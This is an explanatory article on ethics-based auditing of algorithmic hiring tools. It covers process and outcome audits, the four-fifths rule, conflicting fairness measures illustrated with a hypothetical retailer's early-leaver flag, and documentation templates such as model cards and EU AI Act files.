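# Ethics-based auditing of AI systems: how organisations document fairness decisions and whether the process changes outcomes

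## What an ethics-based audit is and what it is meant to achieve

An ethics-based audit is a structured assessment of whether an organisation, process or AI system is consistent with stated ethical principles. Interest in such audits followed the publication of many sets of principles. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reported that more than 75 governments, companies, universities and other bodies had published ethical guidelines for automated systems. The guidelines use different terms but broadly agree on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Adopting them is voluntary, and readers cannot tell from a published guideline whether its publisher follows it, so auditing has been proposed as one way to check.

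A hypothetical retailer fills several hundred jobs a year using a program that scores applications and passes the best-scoring ones to a recruiter. Its website promises that it uses AI fairly, and a trade union has asked it to prove this. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. It bought the program from the vendor, the software firm that built it, and may not know why one application scores higher than another. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warned that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work.

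The retailer could send the union its ethics policy, which would show only that the promise exists. It could also provide the minutes of the meeting where managers decided how high a score an applicant needs, or count how many men and women applied and how many of each the program put forward. The minutes would show the union the process, and the counts would show the outcome. Neither is a good substitute for the other, because managers who deliberate carefully can still screen out women, and a firm can have even numbers by luck without ever discussing the matter.

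### The definition and what it leaves open

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. An organisation may adopt an existing set of principles or norms as the audit standard, such as the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* from the European Commission's expert group, or write its own, provided the set is coherent and justifiable. The term is "ethics-based" rather than "ethical" because it refers to the audit standard, not to how the auditor behaves.

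This freedom exists because some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another, so no auditor could hold a system to all of them. Mökander and colleagues argue that, in an audit, which definition the organisation chooses matters less than whether it states its choice openly and justifies it in public.

A principle-based audit can miss harm. Suppose the retailer's principle is that the program must never consider an applicant's sex. An auditor confirms that the program never receives that information, and the retailer passes. But the program marks down gaps in employment, and more women than men among this retailer's applicants have them, so women still lose out. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), a review of the academic literature, compares the principle-based definition with one from Brown, Davidovic and Hasan. Under their definition,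 an audit assesses an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of the people it affects, then identifies the features that cause it. An auditor using this definition would look for features such as the penalty for employment gaps.

Laine and colleagues adopt the principle-based version for their review, which is easier for an organisation to use when checking its own commitments. However, passing such an audit is only as meaningful as the standard it uses. Mökander and colleagues accept this, writing that auditing is "not morally good in itself" and cannot guarantee good outcomes.

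An ethics-based audit differs from a code of conduct and from a certificate. A company publishes a code of conduct to say what it intends to do, whereas an audit mainly serves to demonstrate adherence to a baseline set beforehand. A certificate is an official document in which a third party attests to a status or level of achievement. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but an organisation can also audit itself for internal purposes without certifying anything.

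The distinction between audits and impact assessments is less clear. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) separates them by their results. An impact or risk assessment is usually an in-house exercise with an open-ended product, such as a ranked list of risks, while an external audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or fail. The auditor therefore needs criteria that the available evidence can settle without ambiguity. "The retailer has calculated selection rates by sex for the past year" is such a criterion, but "the tool is fair" is too vague. Yet when Mökander and colleagues reviewed existing auditing frameworks, they found that most of the procedure came from impact assessment. The organisation describes the system's purpose, sets verifiable criteria and discloses the process, including the data and the parties involved.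 It then assesses the effects on people and their environment, weighs whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, and examines reliability, safety and transparency. Finally, it documents the results and repeats the exercise at intervals.

A legal compliance audit instead uses the law as its standard. Mökander and colleagues confine ethics-based auditing to what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties, and call it a "post-compliance" mechanism. In practice, one audit can cover both. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats ethical, legal and technical audits as complementary. *Impact Matters!* (2026) uses a taxonomy of five types: compliance audits, ethics-based audits, empirical audits that compare a system's inputs with its outputs, technical audits of robustness, and data audits. It classes its own method as broadly ethics-based, with empirical and technical elements. The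 term "ethics-based" therefore describes an audit's standard more than its technique, so a reader who learns that a company has passed an ethics-based audit cannot tell from this alone whether anyone measured what happened to applicants.

### Kinds of audit and who does what

The most useful distinction for judging the evidence is between process audits and outcome audits. In a process audit, the auditor examines procedures, roles and records, usually through interviews and documents. *Can AI be Auditable?* says this approach focuses less on the properties of AI systems than on how the organisations behind them govern their work. The audit of the drug company AstraZeneca was a process audit. In an outcome audit, the auditor measures how a system affects different groups of people. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a narrow outcome audit, called a bias audit, for hiring and promotion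 tools. It covers only statistical differences between groups.

According to Laine and colleagues, the European expert group distinguishes substantive fairness, which includes freedom from bias and equal opportunity, from procedural fairness, which is the ability to contest a decision and seek redress. The retailer could achieve either one without the other. For example, it could give every rejected applicant a proper appeal and still use a biased tool.

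Auditors also differ in what they inspect. In a functionality audit, they examine the rationale behind the system's decisions, such as why employment gaps lower a score and why the retailer automates this decision at all. In a code audit, they read the source code, which a deployer often cannot provide because the vendor holds it. In an impact audit, they investigate the types, severity and prevalence of the system's effects. Mökander and colleagues want to combine elements of all three in one procedure, arguing that most serious failures of automated systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. An auditor who reads only the code would miss a flawed requirement such as a badly chosen target.

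Researchers disagree about who should do the auditing. Laine and colleagues describe internal auditors as working with internal system information and external auditors as typically relying on public information and model outputs. Lam and colleagues insist that an external auditor needs formal access to the system, and they do not count investigations by journalists and other outsiders who lack that access as audits. They regard internal audits as self-assessment. Mökander and colleagues accept an internal unit as the auditor if it works independently of the regular chain of command.

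Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which an external auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the organisation runs the tests and the auditor checks the quality of the evidence. They prefer verification, partly because it is efficient and partly because auditors who run their own tests may not be detached enough to judge them. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. All of them have ties to BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the work from experience but also have a commercial interest in how others define it. Under verification, the union would rely on selection figures that the retailer or its vendor had calculated.

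Whichever form the audit takes, management bears the main responsibility. Managers decide whether to use the tool and must take the steps needed to make it ethically sound. The auditor verifies management's claims and ensures that enough documentation exists to answer a public authority or a rejected applicant. The regulator monitors compliance on behalf of the government and the people subject to the decisions, and can help by standardising report formats and evaluation criteria. In this scheme the auditor has no power to change the program. Mökander and colleagues say that an audit provides decision-makers with information without prescribing how they should act on it.

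They also want the auditor and the system's owner to develop methods together, which is hard to reconcile with the auditor's independence. To stop auditors going easy on clients, they propose revoking the licences of both auditor and client when a system fails. This would require a licensing regime, but in 2021 they found no clear institutional structure for who audits whom. Three years later, Lam and colleagues still found no agreed procedures for compliance and assurance audits of AI.

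### From a record to a fairer decision

Ethics-based auditing rests on a causal argument that Mökander and colleagues make in several places. They argue that following a regular procedure and keeping records makes people in an organisation deliberate. Deliberation leads to different design choices, those choices change how the system behaves, and people then receive fairer treatment. Each step can hold or fail separately, so each needs its own evidence.

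The chain starts with fairness decisions, which determine how a system treats groups: which measure of fairness to use, where to set the threshold, what data to train on and what target to predict. A decision record is a dated document that states the choice, the alternatives, the reasons and the person responsible. Mökander and colleagues expect such a traceable log to let an organisation verify its claims and establish who is accountable for a harm. To test this link, an auditor would check that every system in scope has records, that they predate the launch, and that the threshold in the retailer's record matches the one in the running software. Interviews, documents and the software's settings would provide enough evidence.

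It is harder to establish whether the paperwork makes staff think, because they can fill in a form after they have made up their minds. Mökander and colleagues cite an interview study that gives some reason for doubt. The software developers in it called ethics important in principle but impractical and remote from their daily work. Good evidence would show people considering an option they would otherwise have missed. Drafts and minutes from the time are better evidence than later recollections, and an experiment in which only some teams have to write the record would be better still.

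Then the tool has to change. The retailer might lower the threshold, remove the penalty for employment gaps, or drop the program. A version log would show the change but not whether the audit caused it, since the vendor may have planned the same update for commercial reasons. The evidence therefore has to include some comparison with what would have happened without the audit. Mökander and Floridi (2021) also note in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* that even when auditors find flaws, power asymmetries may prevent anyone from correcting them.

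Changing a system's design does not necessarily change its behaviour. If the retailer deletes applicants' sex from the data, the program may produce almost the same scores from other details that correlate with sex. Running the old and new versions on the same applications would show whether the scores had changed, but it would not establish how the new version behaves in use because, as Mökander and Floridi also point out, test results may be a poor guide to real-world behaviour.

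The last link is the audit's effect on who gets interviewed and hired. Recruiters may ignore the ranking, or interview more women but hire the same number as before. To check for an effect, the organisation needs to compare interviews and hires by group before and after the audit, preferably alongside figures from similar employers that had no audit. It also has to name its measure of fairness in advance, or it can pick whichever one improved.

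The chance of failure grows with each step in such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that every audited organisation keeps good records and that each of the four later steps succeeds in 70 per cent of the cases where the step before it did. Only about 24 per cent of audits (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would then lead to fairer treatment, but an evaluator who looked only at the records would conclude that all of them had succeeded.

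Mökander and colleagues argue for the chain on theoretical grounds, drawing on existing frameworks and tools, and describe the advantages of auditing as potential and far from guaranteed. They conclude that even imperfect procedures "can make a real difference" to how organisations design and deploy systems. This claim concerns the middle of the chain, and it could be true even if applicants fare no better.

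An audit can also lead to change in a way that depends less on anyone's deliberation, when an auditor measures outcomes and publishes them, and outsiders press the organisation to change. Lam and colleagues rely on this when they require at least partial publication of results, so that regulators, affected communities and the public can act. They note that most audit findings remain unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. An organisation whose results stay private is under little pressure to act on them.

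### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Either route needs a way to measure outcomes, and the simplest in common use comes from US employment law. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects or recommends. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Say 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and the program selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group. The retailer's ratio is exactly at the threshold, so it would not be flagged, but it would have fallen to 0.78 and been flagged if the program had selected one fewer woman.

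The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers, calls the four-fifths threshold a "rule of thumb" for keeping enforcement agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. It gives exceptions in both directions. If an employer picks 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.67, which is below the threshold, but the numbers are too small to support a finding. In another example, a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent, so the ratio is about 0.94, well above the threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be turned away.

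Sample size matters to the retailer too. If men and women had the same underlying 45 per cent chance of advancing, the numbers advancing from two groups of 100 would still differ by ten or more about 18 times in 100. With 10,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would almost never produce the same ratio of 0.8.

The legal test of discrimination requires more than an impact ratio. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a claim. First, the complaining party must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Finally, the complaining party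 can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and even there it does not by itself prove causation. It also does not show whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which Burrows treats as the central question of civil rights law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) draws the same distinction in its title and, in its subtitle, accuses the field of algorithmic fairness of "epistemic trespassing".

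The rule's official standing is now also in doubt. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in hiring tools that use AI. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027.

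According to *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a legal analysis in the Daily Report, liability for disparate impact will not disappear with the guidelines. The retailer's public promise that its AI was fair does not depend on them either. The retailer can keep using 0.8 as its own audit standard whatever the agencies decide, but it would then have to explain to the union why it compares selection rates and why it set the threshold at 0.8.

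## Choosing a definition of fairness and recording the reasons

An employer that promises fair treatment has to decide what it will keep equal between groups. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, but a 2018 talk mentioned in Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* listed twenty-one definitions of fairness. Some of the most popular definitions conflict, so an organisation that adopts one usually gives up another. Managers who do not choose a definition get whatever the vendor's developers chose, if the developers considered the question at all. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a review, calls selecting a fairness metric a policy choice and cites a study in which fewer than a quarter of 20 clinical studies reported any such metric.

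### Three measures and one test

Suppose the retailer's vendor offers a feature that flags applicants who are likely to leave within six months. Flagged applicants would not get an interview. Before switching it on, the retailer tests it on 2,000 past hires, because it already knows which of them left early. Half were under 25 when they applied. The base rate of early leaving was 50 per cent in this group and 20 per cent in the older half.

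| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left early | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by the program | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly (left early) | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged wrongly (stayed) | 150 | 60 |
| Selection rate (not flagged) | 50% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |

Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, would require the program to let the same share of each group through to interview. The program lets through 50 per cent of younger people and 80 per cent of older people, an impact ratio of 0.63, so it does not meet this definition. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the measure well suited to employment and university admissions, where the law or an employer's policy may call for equal proportions. The measure does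 not test whether the predictions are right.

Error rates take account of who actually leaves early. The true positive rate is the share of early leavers the program flags, and the false positive rate is the share of stayers it flags. A standard called equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups. Here only the true positive rates match. Among people who would have stayed, younger people are four times as likely as older people to lose an interview.

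Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged. It is 70 per cent in both groups, so a flag is equally likely to be correct whatever the applicant's age. A related standard, calibration, requires people with the same score to be equally likely to leave, whichever group they are in.

The vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the flag as equally reliable for both groups, and the union could just as truthfully object that it wrongly rejects younger people far more often. A well-known American dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, against 23.5 per cent of white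 defendants who did not (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). Its developer, Northpointe, correctly replied that similar proportions of the high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

Some definitions concern individual decisions rather than group rates. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but does not specify what counts as similar. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's protected characteristic had been different. To test this for a 22-year-old applicant, the retailer would have to decide whether an older version of the same person would also have had a longer work history. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a reason to examine more than rates: a model can favour a group on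 one feature and penalise it on another, so that selection rates are equal even though the model applies different logic to each group.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates is a matter of counting. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its precision. In a group of N people, p × N will leave early, and the program correctly flags p × N × TPR of them. For every correct flag it also makes (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. At a precision of 70 per cent, that is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43 wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who would have stayed gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

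FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This is Chouldechova's identity, which holds for any program that either flags people or doesn't. It gives (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.7 = 0.30 for the younger group and (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.7 = 0.075 for the older group. Only the first factor differs, and it is four times as large for the younger group.

This gap can appear even if nobody built a prejudice against younger people into the program. If the vendor keeps precision and the true positive rate equal across the groups, the gap will remain after retraining unless the base rates are the same or the program never flags anyone wrongly. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years, so wherever COMPAS had equal precision for both groups, its false positive rates, its false negative rates or both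 had to differ.

### What equal false positive rates would cost

The retailer could make both false positive rates 30 per cent by flagging older applicants at a lower score. It would then wrongly flag 240 of the 800 older people who stayed, 180 more than before, and no younger person would benefit. Precision for older applicants would also fall sharply, because even if it flagged all 200 older leavers, only 200 of its 440 flags (45 per cent) would be correct.

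The retailer could instead raise the threshold for younger applicants until their rate fell to 7.5 per cent. About 38 younger stayers would then lose an interview, down from 150, but the program would also miss more leavers. How many more depends on how the scores are spread. If the scores of younger leavers and younger stayers follow bell curves of equal width, the program would catch about 174 of the 500 leavers, down from 350. The retailer would wrongly reject about 112 fewer people and let through about 176 more who would soon leave. If it also had to keep precision at 70 per cent in both groups, the identity implies that it would catch only 17.5 per cent of younger leavers.

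Equal selection rates also have a drawback. If the program kept its total of 700 flags but divided them evenly, it would flag 350 older people. Only 200 older people left, so at least 150 of those flags would be wrong.

Darapaneni and colleagues simulated a similar choice with 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. With one threshold for everyone, the groups' false positive rates were 26.7 and 9.3 per cent respectively. Lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate raised its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, but its precision fell from 68.5 to 53.9 per cent and accuracy across both groups fell from 75.1 to 72.9 per cent. They also cite a 2021 study of programmes in criminal justice, education and housing, which found that accuracy usually fell only slightly when developers adjusted the thresholds afterwards. An organisation therefore has to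 measure the loss of accuracy in its own case rather than rely on a vendor's general warning that fairness reduces accuracy.

Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on what each measure is supposed to protect. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and points out that calling the choice a trade-off assumes both measures capture something important. There is some reason to doubt that false positive rates do, because a group's rate depends partly on how many of its stayers score close to the threshold. But the 150 younger people who lose their interviews are harmed whether or not equal false positive rates count as a measure of fairness.

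The retailer can also change what happens to the people it flags. Chouldechova shows that, when a high score brings a harsher penalty, the expected difference in penalty between two groups equals the gap between their flag rates multiplied by the difference between the harsher and milder penalties. For people who would have stayed, the gap in flag rates here is 22.5 percentage points. If a flag led to a ten-minute phone call about shifts instead of a rejection, the gap would be the same size but do much less harm. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues more broadly for this kind of move, from formal fairness to what it calls substantive fairness. It argues that looking only at mathematical definitions makes equitable reform seem less achievable than it is.

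### The decisions behind the measure

Several less visible fairness decisions come before any of these calculations. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) distinguishes a system's mathematical legitimacy, its accuracy at the task its designers set, from its social legitimacy, the rationale for using that task to control an opportunity. Even if a program perfectly predicted who would leave within six months, the retailer would still have to explain why that prediction should decide who gets an interview.

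The choice of target matters most, because every error rate is calculated as if the recorded outcome were the truth. The retailer predicts early leaving because its payroll system records it. If managers give younger staff the worst shifts and some leave as a result, the program will rate the next young applicant lower because of the retailer's own conduct. Darapaneni and colleagues make the same point about tools that predict re-arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol, and about a health algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need.

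The organisation also has to decide which groups to compare. Splitting people at age 25 could hide a problem that affects only young women or only people over 60. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a system in India could pass tests by caste and by gender and still select too few Dalit women, who belong to the lowest-ranked castes. No organisation has enough data to test every combination, so people who know the setting need to pick the groups most at risk.

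The threshold sets how many missed leavers the retailer will accept to avoid one wrongful rejection. A developer may enter this value as a default, but estimates of such values can vary widely. In criminal justice, according to Chouldechova, estimates of how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to flag someone wrongly range from 2.6 times to more than 15 times.

The retailer must also decide whether to collect data on protected characteristics. It knows applicants' ages but may not know their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. Mökander and colleagues note that auditors who lack this information cannot determine whether a disparate impact exists. But storing sensitive characteristics also creates risks. To detect caste disparities without recording anyone's caste, Darapaneni and colleagues suggest comparing results by postcode and submitting invented applications that differ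 only in surname.

Finally, the retailer must decide what recruiters do with the flag. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. Telling recruiters that they may overrule the flag is therefore a weak safeguard. Recruiters could instead write down their own view before they see the flag, then give a reason whether or not they agree with it.

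### A decision record for the retailer

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that a legal duty of "fairness" is incomplete until someone picks a criterion. They want the choice to be explicit, justified for its context, open to challenge and revisited as evidence accumulates, and they want a note of what it sacrifices. A model card, the usual summary of a model's purpose and test results, could hold the figures, but the record also has to show what the managers considered and who disagreed. The record for the flag might read as follows.

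| Entry | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Date and decision | 12 January 2027, seven weeks before launch. The program will flag every applicant with a risk score of 60 or more. The threshold is the same at all ages. Flagged applicants will not get an interview. |
| Measure of fairness | Equal precision for applicants under 25 and applicants aged 25 or over. |
| Evidence | A test on 2,000 past hires. Precision is 70% in both groups. The false positive rate is 30% for younger people and 7.5% for older people. The impact ratio for younger people is 0.63, below our usual standard of 0.8. |
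| Alternative: lower threshold for older applicants | Not adopted. We would wrongly flag 180 more older people per 1,000 and help no younger ones. |
| Alternative: higher threshold for younger applicants | Not adopted. We would miss about 176 more early leavers per 1,000, and we would treat two people with the same score differently because of their age. |
| Alternative: equal selection rates | Not adopted. We would have to flag many older people who are likely to stay. |
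| Alternative: phone flagged applicants | Not adopted for this hiring round. Recruitment estimates that the calls would need two extra staff. |
| Alternative: no flag | Not adopted. Stores lose about six weeks of recruitment and training time for each early leaver. |
| Reasons | A flag should mean the same thing for everyone, and early departures leave the remaining staff short-handed. |
| Who bears the errors | Per 1,000 people in each group, 150 younger and 60 older applicants who would have stayed lose an interview. The stores bear the cost of the 150 younger and 60 older leavers whom the program misses. |
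| Known weaknesses | We tested people we had hired, who may differ from applicants in general. We did not test age and sex together. Our own shift patterns may cause some early departures. |
| Dissent | The union representative objects that applicants bear the harm of wrong flags while the company gains from correct ones, and that two extra staff would cost less than 150 lost opportunities are worth. The head of recruitment agrees. |
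| Sign-off | The director of human resources owns the decision. The head of data vouches for the figures. The company's lawyer has advised on age discrimination. |
| What would reopen the decision | We will interview one in ten flagged applicants, chosen at random, and treat them like any other candidate. We will reopen the decision if fewer than 60% of those we hire leave within six months, if precision differs between the groups by more than ten percentage points, or if an appeal exposes a fault in the reasoning. The decision expires on 12 January 2028. |

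The random interviews let the retailer find out when the flag was wrong about someone. A rejected applicant never gets the chance to stay, so without these interviews the retailer would see only the mistakes that cost it money, the leavers whom the program missed. The dissent entry records an argument the managers rejected and the estimate on which their decision depended, so a later reader can check whether the calls really needed two extra staff.

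The record also makes the retailer's values easier to see than minutes would, because the retailer has written down that it put the convenience of its stores above interviews for 150 younger people per 1,000.

### Whether the reasons matter more than the definition

Mökander and colleagues consider it more important that the retailer publishes this record than which definition it chooses. They think it naive to expect moral and political philosophers to settle their disagreements before anyone builds a system. An audit can reveal the hidden choices, give different stakeholders a voice and help them reach a resolution that is at least "publicly defensible", even if imperfect.

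The argument has an older form in healthcare, where no budget covers every treatment and people disagree about whom to treat first. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set out four conditions for a legitimate decision: decision-makers must publish their reasons, stakeholders must be able to agree that those reasons are relevant, the decision must be open to revision in light of new evidence and arguments, and somebody must enforce the first three conditions. They had first proposed the approach in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), and health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden later applied it. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the approach assumes that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

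Wong applies the framework to algorithms. A program cannot satisfy every fairness measure, just as a health service cannot fund everything, so in both cases somebody has to turn down a reasonable claim. Different measures also serve different people. Judges and parole officers want a risk score to be precise, while defendants want protection from a wrongful high-risk label. At the retailer, managers gain from precision and younger stayers would gain from a lower false positive rate, so a technician who picks the measure also decides whose interest comes first. Wong would therefore require an organisation to explain in plain language who gains and who loses, and would treat its choice as illegitimate if it did not.

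But a carefully justified rule can still be unfair. Even if the retailer published its whole record, a 22-year-old who would have stayed for years would still have lost an interview under a rule that makes this mistake four times as often with younger people. Badano (2017) makes a similar complaint about the healthcare framework in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, arguing that the room it gives to cost-effectiveness can be seriously unfair to individuals whose interests are sacrificed for the sake of groups. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid asks whether the framework leads to fair decisions and answers "not a clear yes". A procedure guarantees a fair result by itself only when there is no separate standard for judging the result, as with a lottery among people who have equal claims. Rid says the framework offers "constrained pure procedural justice", in which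 the procedure determines what is fair only within certain limits.

Daniels and Sabin accept such limits. They say that considerations of justice constrain the decisions in any case, such as the requirement that decisions must not be discriminatory. This may be a modest addition for healthcare budgets, where most disputes concern something else, but it causes real trouble for algorithms, because whether the rule discriminates is exactly what the vendor and the union disagree about. The relevance condition does not avoid the problem either. *The ethical canary*, an article on how health bodies set priorities, reports that critics consider the standard for a relevant reason indeterminate, and adds that people can reasonably disagree about procedures too.

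The best reply to the objection relies on contestability, meaning that the people affected can challenge a decision and get it changed. Publishing the reasons does not make an unfair rule fair, but it helps people who suspect the rule is unfair see what to challenge. After reading the retailer's record, the union could show that one extra recruiter could make all the calls and ask the retailer to reconsider its refusal to phone flagged applicants. Without that record, the union would have had to guess which assumption to challenge. *Predictably unequal*, an article on clinical algorithms, adds that returning the decision to a human would only obscure the conflict between fairness norms, whereas a formal prediction exposes it to scrutiny.

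Reasons also have some value whatever the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes the complaint of being treated worse than others from the complaint of not being treated as one should have been. American constitutional law handles the second complaint mainly under due process. An applicant who gets no explanation and no appeal has this complaint even if the error rates are equal. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *“Just” accuracy?* that accuracy alone is not enough when doctors use AI to allocate scarce medical resources, because procedural fairness requires explainable systems.

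An explanation addressed to one person is a weak basis for a challenge, though. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that current methods of explaining government algorithms promise to empower individuals but leave them dependent on experts and officials. Pamuk favours explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power. In the retailer's case, telling one applicant by letter that a short work history raised their score would not reveal the gap between 30 and 7.5 per cent, which the union can find only in the figures for both groups.

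The reply from contestability has two weaknesses. A successful challenge comes too late for the people the retailer has already rejected, and a challenge can succeed only if someone can make the retailer change its decision. Daniels and Sabin's fourth condition, enforcement, matters so much for this second reason, and a private employer that writes its own audit standard may have nobody to enforce it.

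Mökander and colleagues therefore claim too much if they mean that any definition is acceptable once an organisation has explained it. Lowering the threshold for older applicants would equalise the false positive rates, and the retailer could defend it in public as equal treatment, but it would wrong 180 more people and benefit none of the younger people it was meant to help. The claim is more plausible when each option protects somebody, as with keeping one threshold or raising it for younger applicants. Even then, Wong reports a stricter test, under which the retailer would choose the option most acceptable to the people with most reason to reject it. Those people are probably the younger applicants who would have stayed, and they would choose the phone call.

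## The documents organisations keep and whether writing them changes decisions

The retailer designed its own decision record. Most organisations start from a published template instead, and a few laws prescribe one. The templates cover different things for different readers, so a company can complete several without recording why it chose one measure of fairness over another. The case for ethics-based auditing depends on the assumption that people think harder about a decision when they have to write it down. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tested parts of this assumption, mostly in small studies.

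### What each document covers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that every machine learning dataset should come with a standard description, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and recommended uses. One question, quoted by Boyd (2020) in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, is whether future users need to know anything to avoid "uses that could result in unfair treatment of individuals or groups". The main reader is an engineer about to train a model on data somebody else collected.

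A model card describes a trained model. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) lists the nine sections of the original 2019 proposal, three of which deal directly with fairness. The "factors" section names the groups for which the model might perform differently. "Quantitative analyses" gives results for each group and for combinations of groups, and "ethical considerations" covers sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them. Developers and buyers read the card when choosing a model.

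Teams use a fairness checklist during a project. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, drew one up with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It runs from the first idea to updates after launch, and its items include defining fairness criteria and later testing the system against them. The published version, Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, includes a warning that a team may overlook harms to people who belong to several groups if it considers each group separately. The team completes the checklist for its own use, and outsiders learn little from a ticked item unless the team also keeps notes.

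Governments also have their own templates. Canadian federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. It is a questionnaire whose score puts the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review. Many of the fairness questions are about procedure, such as whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias. In the UK, central government departments use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish what a tool does, who owns it, what part it plays in decisions and what risks it carries. Both documents are meant for the public as well as officials.

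Developers who follow IEEE 7003-2024, the engineering association IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias, keep a "bias profile" throughout a system's life. The profile covers who might be affected, how well the data represent them, which risks the developers accepted and how they monitor for new ones. An auditor could use it to see how the developers' view of a risk changed over time, which a model card written at launch cannot show.

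The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for systems that it classes as high-risk, including programs for scanning CVs. The provider, usually the vendor, must prepare this documentation before it sells the system and then keep the file up to date. According to Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) in *Simplifying software compliance*, the file must cover design choices, training data, the system's logic, performance measures, potential biases and steps to reduce risk. Other articles of the Act, according to *Can AI be Auditable?*, require a risk management system, data governance and logs of the system's performance. Regulators can demand the technical file, but the vendor does not have to publish it.

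Deployers write the Act's other document, the fundamental rights impact assessment. It describes which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who oversees it and how people can complain. But the Act as adopted in 2024 requires it mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants would not need one.

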